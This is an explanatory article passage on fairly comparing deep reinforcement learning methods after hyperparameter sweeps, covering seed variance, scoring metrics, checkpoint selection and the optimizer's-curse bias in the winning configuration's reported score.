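# Comparing deep reinforcement learning methods fairly after a hyperparameter sweep

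## What a hyperparameter sweep is and how its winner is usually chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually another program such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it observes the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the game is over, the robot falls or the time runs out. The agent's task is to collect as much reward per episode as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to increase this reward. Researchers track progress with a learning curve, which plots reward per episode against the number of training steps.

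Hyperparameters are the settings a person must choose before training begins. Examples are the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards the agent for varying its actions. One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration, and it can decide whether the agent learns at all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a widely used method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. When the network that picks the actions had two hidden layers of 64 units, the agents averaged a reward of 2,790. With layers of 400 and 300 units and the other settings unchanged, they averaged 61. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate. Hyperparameters often interact in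 this way, so a researcher cannot safely choose them one by one.

A paper that proposes a new method normally compares it with an existing method, called the baseline, and a badly configured baseline is easy to beat. Researchers therefore run a hyperparameter sweep, in which they train a method under many configurations and keep the one that scores best.

### Why two runs of the same code differ

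A run is one training of one configuration. Two runs of the same code rarely end with the same reward. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares agents with laboratory rats, which differ in how fast they learn a maze even within one subspecies. Some of the difference between agents comes from the network's initial weights, which the program draws at random. The rest comes from experience. An agent explores by acting partly at random, and many environments add more randomness, for instance in the starting position. In most other machine learning every run uses the same dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, so a lucky discovery or a bad fall early on changes what it learns from afterwards.

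Agents trained with the same configuration can get widely varying scores, and the distribution can be lopsided. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with one configuration of DQN (deep Q-network, a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action) on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock itself out of a valley. After 100,000 steps, an agent's most likely score was about −450, but some agents reached about −250. The average was about −425, a score that few of the agents got.

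Computers generate random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Researchers use seeds to label runs, so "five seeds" means five runs that differ only in their random choices. However, two runs with the same seed can still differ. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can vary, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. A difference in the last decimal place can eventually change one action, after which the two runs gather different data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that runs on graphics processors may not match bit for bit, and that the software setting for repeatable arithmetic can slow training and may not cover every operation. Because such effects are hard to tell apart when they act together, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement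 Learning* (2018) studied individual sources of variation in isolation.

Henderson and colleagues gave an early warning that this spread can make a comparison misleading. They ran one configuration of TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO) ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves looked like the work of different methods, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, that means chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 600 comparisons, yet both groups came from the same code with the same settings. This one split shows that five-seed averages can mislead this badly, but not how often they do. The paper's supplement shows similar splits for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

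Few researchers at the time ran more than five seeds. Of seven well-known papers listed in the same supplement, four used three or five runs, one used between three and nine, and two reported only their best few. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several known code libraries included a search for the best random seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) started from the split of ten runs and examined how many seeds a researcher needs.

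### The usual procedure

A sweep has to pick a winner in spite of this noise. The common way of doing so has a single stage, and with small variations it goes like this:

1. Choose a few values for each hyperparameter and form every combination of them. This is the cross-product, or grid.
2. Train each configuration with the same number of seeds, often five.
3. Reduce each run to one number. This may be the test reward, the average reward per episode of the trained agent, or the area under the curve (AUC), the average reward over the whole of training.
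4. Take the median of those numbers over the seeds of each configuration.
5. Rank the configurations by their medians and keep the top one.
6. Plot the winner's median learning curve, with a shaded band from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its seeds.
7. Do the same for the baseline and put both curves on one chart.

A sweep with H configurations and N seeds takes N × H runs. In a grid, H is the product of the number of values tried for each hyperparameter, so it grows quickly. Three hyperparameters with five values each give 125 configurations, or 625 runs at five seeds. Some researchers instead draw configurations at random from a range. To choose a winner, some rank configurations by their mean result across seeds, or by a score that penalises unsteady configurations.

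In the single-stage version, step 6 plots the same runs that put the winning configuration first in step 5. That configuration ranked first partly because it is good and partly because its runs happened to go well. Reusing those runs makes the reported score too high on average, and this bias grows with the number of configurations and the noise.

In other areas of machine learning, researchers guard against this by tuning on one part of a dataset and reporting the score on another part that played no role in the tuning. A reinforcement learning sweep normally has no held-out data. The test reward comes from letting the trained agent play more episodes in the environment where it trained, so it is a weaker check than a test score in other fields. Patterson and colleagues remark that train and test splits and cross-validation (training on one part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation)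 either differ in reinforcement learning or do not exist there. A researcher can set aside new seeds to use in place of held-out data. Patterson and colleagues recommend doing at least this, and they describe single-stage tuning and tuning by hand as common in the literature.

### What published sweeps look like

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) closely followed the single-stage pattern in an early and influential paper, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, which compared eight learning methods on 31 simulated control tasks. For most of the methods, they ran a grid search on two tasks from each category, with five seeds per hyperparameter setting. They ranked the settings by mean return minus standard deviation, which penalizes settings whose runs vary widely. On the other tasks, they tried both winners from the same category and reported whichever did better,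 which added a second, smaller selection. The results table also uses five seeds, and the paper describes no further runs for the winners.

Duan and colleagues kept DDPG's hyperparameters from the paper that introduced it but tuned TRPO's step size over a range from 0.001 to 5. They report the search ranges but not the number of grid points, so a reader cannot work out how many configurations they tried for each method. Even so, they reported more than many papers did. A year later, Henderson and colleagues complained that authors often leave out the range of values they considered.

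A second paper from 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues), selected individual runs. It introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and three related methods, which train many copies of an agent in parallel. To compare learning speed with DQN on five Atari games, the researchers ran each new method 50 times, each time with a random learning rate and new starting weights, and plotted the average of the best five runs. The DQN curve was the average of five seeds at fixed hyperparameters. The chart therefore compared the top tenth of a search with five ordinary DQN runs. The researchers disclose this in the caption and also report the scores of all 50 A3C runs, which show that a wide range of learning rates work. For the main results, they used a sounder procedure, tuning on six games and then using the same hyperparameters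 on all 57 games.

More recent work often separates choosing the winning configuration from reporting its performance. Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, proposed AVG (action value gradient), a method for robots whose computers are too small to store past experience. They compared it with three other methods that learn from only the latest step, and tuned all four by random search on five simulated robots. For each method, they trained 300 configurations on each robot, with ten seeds per configuration and two million steps per run, for a total of 3,000 runs per method per robot. They ranked the configurations by average return over the run, which amounts to the AUC, and picked a winner for each method on each robot.

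They then reran the winning configurations with 30 seeds and ten million steps. The published curves come from these longer runs, not from the ten runs used to pick each winner. The paper does not state whether the 30 seeds were new or included the original ten. If they overlapped, a run that started from lucky weights in the search could start from the same weights in the longer runs, and some of that luck would carry over to the published results.

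Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, put much more weight on the final runs. They compared methods that let an agent consult an existing controller, such as the feedback loop that already runs an industrial furnace. Each method got 30 trials in Optuna, a library that proposes new configurations based on earlier scores. A three-phase procedure narrowed these down, and the final phase used 100 seeds per configuration on three of the four tasks and 50 on the fourth. Each run trained for a million steps, and its score was its mean return over the last 200,000. They report the interquartile mean across seeds, which is the mean of the middle half of the scores.

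In their accounts, the three phases took about 295, 258 and 51 hours of GPU time. The last phase, with all its seeds, took about a twelfth of the total, so most of the compute in a sweep like this goes to the search. Researchers with enough compute for the search can usually run the winner again.

### Two equal methods with unequal grids

Suppose a researcher uses the single-stage procedure to compare a new method, B, with a baseline, A. For A, the researcher tries every combination of four learning rates and three entropy coefficients, which makes 12 configurations. B is A with an extra term in its training objective. The researcher tries eight values of that term's coefficient with each of the 12 combinations, so B has 96 configurations. The researcher runs each configuration with five seeds, for a total of 60 runs of A and 480 of B.

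This can happen without anyone cheating. B has one more hyperparameter than A, nobody yet knows a good value for it, and trying eight values is a modest search compared with those in the papers above.

Now suppose that the extra term does nothing and that the other settings make no difference either. Every configuration of both methods has a true score of 1,000, the average over a very large number of runs. Single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 100, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about two runs in three land between 900 and 1,100. In real sweeps, some configurations are much better than others, some never learn, and the distribution of scores across seeds can have two peaks, as it did on Mountain Car. The simplified case is useful because we know the right answer beforehand. A and B are tied, so any gap between their curves comes from the way the researcher picked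 them.

The researcher does not know this and sees only 540 scores. The median of five runs will typically be a few tens of points above or below 1,000, and ranking the medians does not show whether a high one reflects a good configuration or chance. The highest of 12 such medians becomes the curve for A, and the highest of 96 becomes the curve for B.

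## Scoring each configuration: final reward, area under the curve, median or mean

To rank the configurations, the researcher must first reduce each learning curve to a number and then combine each configuration's five numbers. The method chosen for either step can change which configuration comes first.

### From a learning curve to a number

The final test reward uses only the end of the curve, while AUC uses all of it. Suppose that tests after $s_1, \dots, s_n$ training steps gave rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* joins these points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath:

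$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=2}^{n} (s_i - s_{i-1})\,(r_{i-1} + r_i)$$

Dividing by the number of training steps turns the area into an average reward.

The two numbers can disagree. Leave the tied methods A and B aside for a moment and take two configurations that really differ, one with a high learning rate and one with a low one:

| Training steps | 0 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
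|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 0 | 700 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Low learning rate | 0 | 100 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The low learning rate had a higher final reward than the high one (1,100 versus 900) but a lower AUC (530 versus 770). The AUC ranking depends on when training stops. If both curves stayed flat after the last test, the low learning rate would overtake the high one on AUC at about 2.2 million steps.

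Final reward suits an agent that is trained in a simulator and then used without further learning, because its performance during training doesn't matter. AUC suits an agent that learns on the job, where every poor episode matters. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, call the average return during learning the natural metric for such an agent.

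For an agent of that kind, the AUC should come from the rewards it collects while training, including those from exploratory actions. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) calculated it this way in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. Every 10,000 steps they recorded the average return of the last 100 training episodes, and they summed these records over 300,000 steps. They then chose the learning rate with the best sum, averaged over five runs. An AUC calculated from separate test episodes leaves out any reward the agent loses by exploring between tests. The two kinds of learning curve look alike when plotted, and Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to justify whichever they use.

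Averaging over episodes also gives a different result from averaging over steps. Suppose the reward is −1 per step, and an agent needs 10,000 steps to finish its first episode, then 100 steps for each of the next 100 episodes. Its average return over episodes is −198. If each step is assigned the return of its episode, the average over steps is −5,050, because the agent spent half its training steps in the first episode. Patterson and colleagues prefer to average over steps so that they compare agents with equal amounts of experience. For the same reason, they train every agent for a fixed number of steps rather than episodes.

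AUC can hide a collapse in performance. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. On the Atari game Centipede, an older method with hand-designed features reached a high score early and then lost it. DQN was steadier but never came near that peak, which was high enough to make the older method look much better on AUC. They recommend instead reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, and doing this at several points during training. Their own benchmark uses the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

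Averaging over a late stretch of training also reduces the effect of luck in a single final test, though it may not change the conclusion. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) introduces a method for learning from recorded data and tests it on the OGBench benchmark. The final agents averaged 75.0, and averaging each run's results at 800,000, 900,000 and one million steps gave 73.1. Both scores are well above 60.3, the highest rival score the paper discusses for that benchmark.

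A researcher who cares only about learning speed can record the number of steps an agent takes to reach a chosen reward. An agent can reach that reward in a lucky early test long before it can do so reliably, so Patterson and colleagues suggest waiting until it succeeds in, say, three tests in a row. They admit that the choice of three has no theoretical basis.

There is little evidence on which metric picks better configurations. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) describes an automatic search for extra training objectives and includes a small test. It compared the ten best candidates by AUC with the ten best by score at 100,000 steps and at 500,000 steps. The AUC group had the best-looking learning curves, with a good balance of learning speed and final performance. That was a judgement by eye, and a researcher who cared only about final performance might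 have judged differently.

Researchers should choose the metric before the sweep. Someone who computes final reward, AUC and speed for a new method and then reports the most flattering one is selecting among metrics as well as configurations. Patterson and colleagues allow researchers to explore several metrics early on, but want the choice settled before the final experiments, which should include environments not used in that exploration.

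### The best checkpoint

Agents often get worse partway through training, as in Centipede. Many researchers therefore save copies of the agent at intervals, called checkpoints, test each one and report the best result, since anyone using the agent would want the best copy. Picking the best checkpoint in each run pushes scores up, because each test covers a limited number of episodes and the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Choosing the best of many configurations pushes scores up for the same reason. A method tested at 50 checkpoints also gets more chances at a lucky result than one tested at ten.

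Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much the scoring protocol matters on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. They trained DER (data-efficient Rainbow) 100 times on every game. The usual protocol tests each agent once, after training, but the published results for a competing method, CURL, used the maximum over ten tests during training. When they scored DER the way CURL had been scored, its results were far above those published for CURL. The gap between the two protocols was larger than the real difference between the methods. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but under equal scoring the evidence strongly favoured DER.

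They repeated the exercise for SUNRISE, whose published score used the best of eight hyperparameter configurations for each game, with three runs per configuration. They gave DER a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect, which made its eight configurations identical. Picking the best of these for each game was enough to account for much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER. The dummy hyperparameter has the same role as the useless extra term in method B.

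*BiGym 2.0* (2026) tests simulated humanoid robots on household tasks, evaluating about 20 checkpoints per run for 100 episodes each. For each method, the paper compares the average of each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. The best-checkpoint average was higher by 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the method. Part of the gap comes from a real decline in performance during training. On the task of closing a dishwasher, the method with the largest gap peaked at a 97.0% success rate on average and ended at 27.2%. The researchers report the last-five average because they could fix that rule in advance.

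*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to language models, rescored 24 training setups. Using the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. The main results held because both groups gained about equally, but several rankings separated by less than a point changed.

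If a maximum is reported because people would in practice train several agents and keep the best, Agarwal and colleagues argue that "train N agents and keep the best" is the method under test, and that one maximum is a single run of it. A fair test would repeat the whole procedure several times and count the extra training as part of the method's training budget.

To correct for luck in the tests with less computation, Machado and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint from one set of test episodes and scoring it on a fresh set. This removes the bias for that agent but still hides how unstable its training was. If the fresh score is lower than the score used to choose the checkpoint, the difference includes the luck of the first test, and the researcher should report the fresh score.

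Using the last checkpoint has a drawback too. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many software libraries return the final agent by default, although it may not be the best one seen in training. For comparisons, though, this rule treats every method the same way and leaves no room for choosing a checkpoint.

### Combining the seeds

Each configuration now has one score per seed, $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(N)}$ in increasing order. The mean is their sum divided by N. The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when N is even. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With five seeds, a quarter is 1.25 runs, and a simple convention is to round down to one, which leaves the middle three. The worst case is the lowest score.

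All four summaries vary from one set of seeds to the next. A summary's standard error is its standard deviation over many repeats of the whole set of runs. For the mean, this is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single runs. The standard errors of the other three come from the theory of order statistics. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed, and its last column uses the sweep of A and B, where $\sigma$ is 100.

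| Summary of five seeds | Formula | Standard error | For A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $(x_{(1)} + \dots + x_{(5)})/5$ | 0.45σ | 45 |
| IQM | $(x_{(2)} + x_{(3)} + x_{(4)})/3$ | 0.48σ | 48 |
| Median | $x_{(3)}$ | 0.54σ | 54 |
| Worst case | $x_{(1)}$ | 0.67σ | 67 |

When scores are normally distributed, the median is less precise than the mean. The median of five seeds is about as precise as the mean of 3.5. With many seeds, the median's standard error approaches $1.25\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so it needs 57% more runs to match the mean. The worst score is even noisier. With five seeds, it is on average 1.16σ below the true mean, and this gap grows with every extra seed, so the worst of five runs can't be fairly compared with the worst of ten.

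The median is less sensitive than the mean to a single extreme run. If five runs score 980, 1,000, 1,020, 1,040 and, because one agent learned a disastrous policy, −5,000, the mean is −192 and the median is 1,000. Changing one run's score, by any amount, can move the median no further than the next score above or below it.

Even the best of these summaries has a standard error of 45 points, so a ranking of configurations a few points apart means little. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this uncertainty when ranking hyperparameter values. It computes the IQM over five seeds with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true score, and treats hyperparameter values with overlapping intervals as tied. Three values tied for first place all get rank 2, the average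 of ranks 1, 2 and 3.

Some researchers subtract a penalty for unsteadiness, as Duan and colleagues did when they ranked settings by mean minus standard deviation. The kind of variation they penalize matters. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested a penalty based on how much one trained agent's score varies between episodes, averaging the result over three seeds. With this penalty, they found agents that were much more consistent from episode to episode, with average performance about as good or better. However, this penalty does little to identify a configuration that trains a steady, competent agent with one seed and a steady, useless one with the next.

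### When runs either succeed or fail

The bell curve is often a bad description of reinforcement learning, because some runs learn the task and others never do. Suppose a successful run scores 1,000 and a failed one scores 0. The summaries of five seeds are then:

| Failed runs out of five | Mean | IQM | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
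| 2 | 600 | 667 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a configuration is run five times, and each run scores 1,000 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each failure lowers the mean by 200. The median stays at 1,000 through the first two failures and drops to 0 at the third. It would still be 1,000 if the first two failed runs had scored −5,000. This makes the median robust to a freak run, but it also hides a failure rate of two in five.

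In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) found such a split in Cartpole, one of the simplest tasks in the field, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained DQN 250 times with the default hyperparameters from a public code library and scored each run by its average return over all episodes completed in 100,000 steps. About 70% of the runs scored near 20, no better than acting at random, and the other 30% scored near 250.

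With those figures, the mean is about 89, which is not typical of either group. The median is about 20 and the IQM about 43. Estimates from only a few seeds vary widely. The mean of three seeds will be near 20, 97, 173 or 250, depending on how many succeed. The median of five is near 250 whenever at least three succeed, which happens 16% of the time, so a sweep with many such configurations will probably contain one that looks excellent. Mean minus standard deviation is about −16, which ranks this configuration below one that fails every time and scores 20.

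The choice of summary statistic can also change which learning rate looks best. Patterson and colleagues compared the distributions of DQN's Cartpole scores for four learning rates. They would choose $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001) based on the best runs, $2^{-9}$ (about 0.002) based on the mean, and $2^{-7}$ (about 0.008) based on the worst runs, to make a catastrophic failure less likely. Someone who can train many agents and keep one may prefer the learning rate with the best peak, while someone who gets a single attempt should prefer the safe one.

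In Puddle World, where the agent is penalized for entering puddles, the distribution of returns across runs had peaks at about −600 and −200 at every learning rate. Lowering the learning rate left the peaks in place but moved more runs to the better one. As more runs move, the mean rises smoothly, but the median of a large number of runs stays near −600 until about half of them reach the better peak, then jumps to about −200.

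Rare failures cause a different problem, because a small sample may contain none, and then no summary can reveal them. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues describe DQN on a version of Puddle World where about one run in 20 did very badly. Ten runs had a 60% chance of missing these failures, and at the same rate five runs have a 77% chance. The guide also cautions against using the IQM on the seeds of one environment, since the runs it drops may be the most informative. In their experiments, some DQN agents flew their lunar lander into space and others learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and cutting such runs from the average hides a defect of the method.

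For a sweep in one environment, the mean is a sensible default if failures matter in proportion to their size, and the median is defensible if the goal is to describe a typical run. In either case, a plot of the individual scores shows any split between good and bad runs that a single number would hide, and five points per configuration are few enough to plot.

### The median in Atari papers

Papers that use the Atari games often report a "median score" that has little to do with the median over seeds. The researchers first rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. They average the seeds within each game and then take the median of these averages across the games:

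$$\text{median over games } m \text{ of } \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{m,n}\right)$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run n on game m. The seeds enter only through a mean.

Agarwal and colleagues criticise this median because a method can score zero on almost half the games without changing it. On Atari 100k, they found that estimating it well took 50 to 100 runs per game. It was also biased with few runs. For one method, SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead of 0.08 over a rival. This bias arises because noise in each game's average score changes the order of 26 very different games. But the median of five seeds in a single environment is unbiased if the scores are symmetric around their mean, as in the sweep of A and B. Its drawback there is a larger standard error than the mean's.

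Their argument for the IQM does not transfer directly either. They pool the runs from all the games before trimming, so 26 games with five seeds give 130 scores, and the IQM drops about 32 at each end. Trimming helps there because some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and scores from either kind can distort an average. With five seeds of one configuration in one environment, the IQM drops the best and worst runs. If the scores are bell-shaped, this makes it slightly less precise than the mean. For A and B, the standard error is 48 points for the IQM and 45 for the mean.

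## Why the best configuration's score is too high

Each five-seed median in the sweep of A and B is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of 12 or 96 such medians is too high on average.

### The inequality

Suppose a sweep has K configurations with true scores $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, and the five-seed medians $x_1, \dots, x_K$ estimate them. Let b be the configuration with the highest true score, and let the winner, w, be the one with the highest estimate. The researcher knows w but not b.

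In every sweep $x_w \ge x_b$, because no estimate is higher than the winner's. Now imagine repeating the whole sweep many times with new seeds and averaging the results, which the symbol E denotes. The configuration b is the same in every repeat, so its estimates average out to its true score. The winner's estimates can't average less than that:

$$E\big[\max_k x_k\big] \;\ge\; E[x_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;=\; \max_k \mu_k$$

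Patterson and colleagues give this inequality in their 2023 guide and compare it with an effect in Q-learning, the method behind DQN. Q-learning takes the maximum over noisy estimates of each action's value, so it tends to overestimate the value of the best action.

The inequality compares the winner's reported score with the best true score in the sweep. Comparing it with the winner's own true score takes one more step:

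$$x_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; x_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; x_b - \mu_b$$

The left step holds because no configuration has a higher true score than b, and the right step because no configuration has a higher estimate than w. The last term averages zero, so the optimistic bias, which is the average of the first term, is zero or more. This form of the proof comes from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which present a theorem that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006. They called the effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

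The proof assumes only that each configuration's estimated score is correct on average. It holds even if the scores aren't normally distributed, the runs aren't independent, or the configurations have different numbers of seeds. The bias is positive unless the truly best configuration always gets the highest estimate, in which case it is zero.

Patterson and colleagues imagine a method with two identical configurations, then 100, then 1,000. The method never changes, but its reported score, the best configuration's, keeps rising. If the method is the researcher's own, readers will overestimate it. If it is the baseline, the researcher may abandon a useful idea because it compares poorly with the inflated score.

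In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) applied an older version of this warning to deep reinforcement learning. In 2000, David Jensen and Paul Cohen gave the name "multiple comparison procedure" to any process that generates several items, estimates a score for each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Clary and colleagues pointed out that choosing among trained agents is such a process. They wrote that the bias grows with the number of agents and the variability of their performance, and when there are fewer or shorter test episodes.

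### The size of the bias when all configurations are equal

For A and B, every true score is the same, and the bias depends on only two things. Let s be the standard error of each configuration's estimate, and assume that the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve. Each estimate is then the true score plus s times a standard normal number, one drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is the true score plus s times the highest of K such numbers, so

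$$\text{bias} = s \cdot m_K, \qquad m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, K\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz$$

Here $m_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal numbers, $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one number falls below z. The maximum falls below z only if all K numbers do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$. The integral averages over this distribution of the maximum. Averaging the highest of K random draws over a few thousand repetitions also estimates $m_K$.

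The median of five seeds has a standard error of 53.6 points in the running example, which gives these results:

| Configurations | $m_K$ | Bias | Winner's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 30 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 62 | 1,062 |
| 12 (method A) | 1.63 | 87 | 1,087 |
| 96 (method B) | 2.49 | 134 | 1,134 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 174 | 1,174 |

The whole difference between A's 1,087 and B's 1,134 comes from the size of the search.

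The bias grows quickly at first and then slowly. A second configuration adds 30 points, while doubling B's search from 96 configurations to 192 would add about 13. A common shortcut, $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, describes this slow growth but is too high for sweeps of ordinary size, giving 2.23 for 12 configurations and 3.02 for 96. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows the same problem with four candidates, where the shortcut gives 1.67 and the true value is 1.03.

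The bias is proportional to s, so using four times as many seeds roughly halves it. It also depends on the summary statistic. If the researcher ranked configurations by the mean of five seeds, which has a standard error of 45, the bias would be 73 points for A and 111 for B.

These are averages, but the winner's score is also very likely to be too high in any individual sweep. A's winner scores below 1,000 only if all 12 medians fall below 1,000, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening.

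The formula assumes that luck affects each configuration's score independently. But researchers often train every configuration with the same few seeds, and a seed that gives an easy start might help all of them. In the pages that Ben-Haim reproduces, Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the two are independent, but only half the time if they always have the same error, in which case the bias disappears.

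Between these extremes, if every pair of estimates has correlation $\rho$, the bias is $s \, m_K \sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would lower A's bias to 62 points and B's to 94. In deep reinforcement learning the correlation is probably much smaller, because a different learning rate soon changes the course of training, even from the same starting weights.

### When some configurations really are better

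Real configurations differ, and this shrinks the bias. Suppose the true scores themselves follow a bell curve with standard deviation t. The estimates then spread more widely, with standard deviation $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, and the winner's estimate is on average $m_K\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above that of a typical configuration. Part of this lead is real and part is luck. With bell curves the two parts are in proportion to the variances, so luck accounts for a share $s^2/(t^2+s^2)$. Multiplying the lead by this share gives the bias:

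$$\text{bias} = m_K \sqrt{t^2+s^2} \cdot \frac{s^2}{t^2+s^2} = \frac{m_K\, s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

When t is zero, this reduces to $s \cdot m_K$.

Suppose the true scores of 96 configurations average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and the standard error of each estimate is still 53.6. The estimated scores then have a standard deviation of 113. On average, the winner's reported score is 1,283 and its true score is 1,220, so the bias is 63 points, less than half of B's. This bias makes up 22% of the winner's reported lead over the sweep's average.

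Hu and Tang derive the same formula and test it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. At each step, the system scores four rewrites on a small set of questions and keeps the best. Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on separate questions to measure what fraction of the winner's lead was real. Across nine set-ups, with 8 to 256 questions used for choosing, the formula's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real.

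The formula did worse where a few rewrites were disastrous, and in those cases it overstated the real part. Reinforcement learning sweeps can also include very bad results, since some configurations never learn. As an extreme example, suppose half of the 96 configurations score 0 and the other half tie at 1,000. The standard deviation of the true scores is then 500, and the formula predicts a bias of 14 points. But the configurations that score 0 can never win, so the sweep is really choosing among 48 equal configurations, and its bias is about 120 points.

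The spread therefore matters only among the configurations that could plausibly come first. A configuration 300 points behind the leader would need more than five standard errors of luck to come first, so adding dozens like it barely changes the result. One that is 10 points behind is almost as likely to come first as an exact copy of the leader.

Sweeps often have many such near-ties. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tried 200 configurations for each pairing of a learning algorithm and a dataset. The choice of hyperparameters caused more variation than the choice of seed over the whole sweep, but about the same amount among the top quarter of configurations. If true scores in that top quarter vary as much as single runs of one configuration do, then about half of the winner's lead over the group is luck when each configuration is run once. With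 the median of five runs, luck accounts for roughly 22% of the lead, as in the example above.

Smith and Winkler worked out how the bias fades as options move apart. They took three options with evenly spaced true values and unbiased estimates. The 2006 paper's figures for this case were wrong because of an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. Here are the corrected results, converted to points with a standard error of 53.6:

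| Gap between neighbouring true scores | Bias | Chance that the truly best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 33% |
| 21 | 42 | 50% |
| 54 | 29 | 73% |
| 107 | 11 | 92% |
| 161 | 4 | 98% |

When three configurations' true scores are one standard error apart, the best one wins 73% of the time, but the bias in the winner's score is still almost two thirds of what it is when all three are tied. Choosing the best configuration does not remove the bias, because that configuration is more likely to win when its estimate happens to be high.

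So far every configuration has had the same amount of noise. If some are more erratic than others, the sweep favours the erratic ones, as Clary and colleagues warned. Suppose six configurations have a true score of 1,000 and a standard error of 20, and six others have a true score of 950 and a standard error of 100. One of the erratic configurations comes first in about 78% of sweeps, although all six are worse. To see how much noise testing alone can add, Clary and colleagues trained three methods with ten seeds on five Atari games and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the scores of the PPO agents covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, so a short test gives a poor estimate of an agent's average score.

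### When runs succeed or fail

Suppose that each of 12 equal configurations succeeds in 30% of its runs, like DQN on Cartpole, and that a successful run again scores 1,000 and a failed one 0. The 16% chance of a successful median comes from adding up the cases with three, four and five successes:

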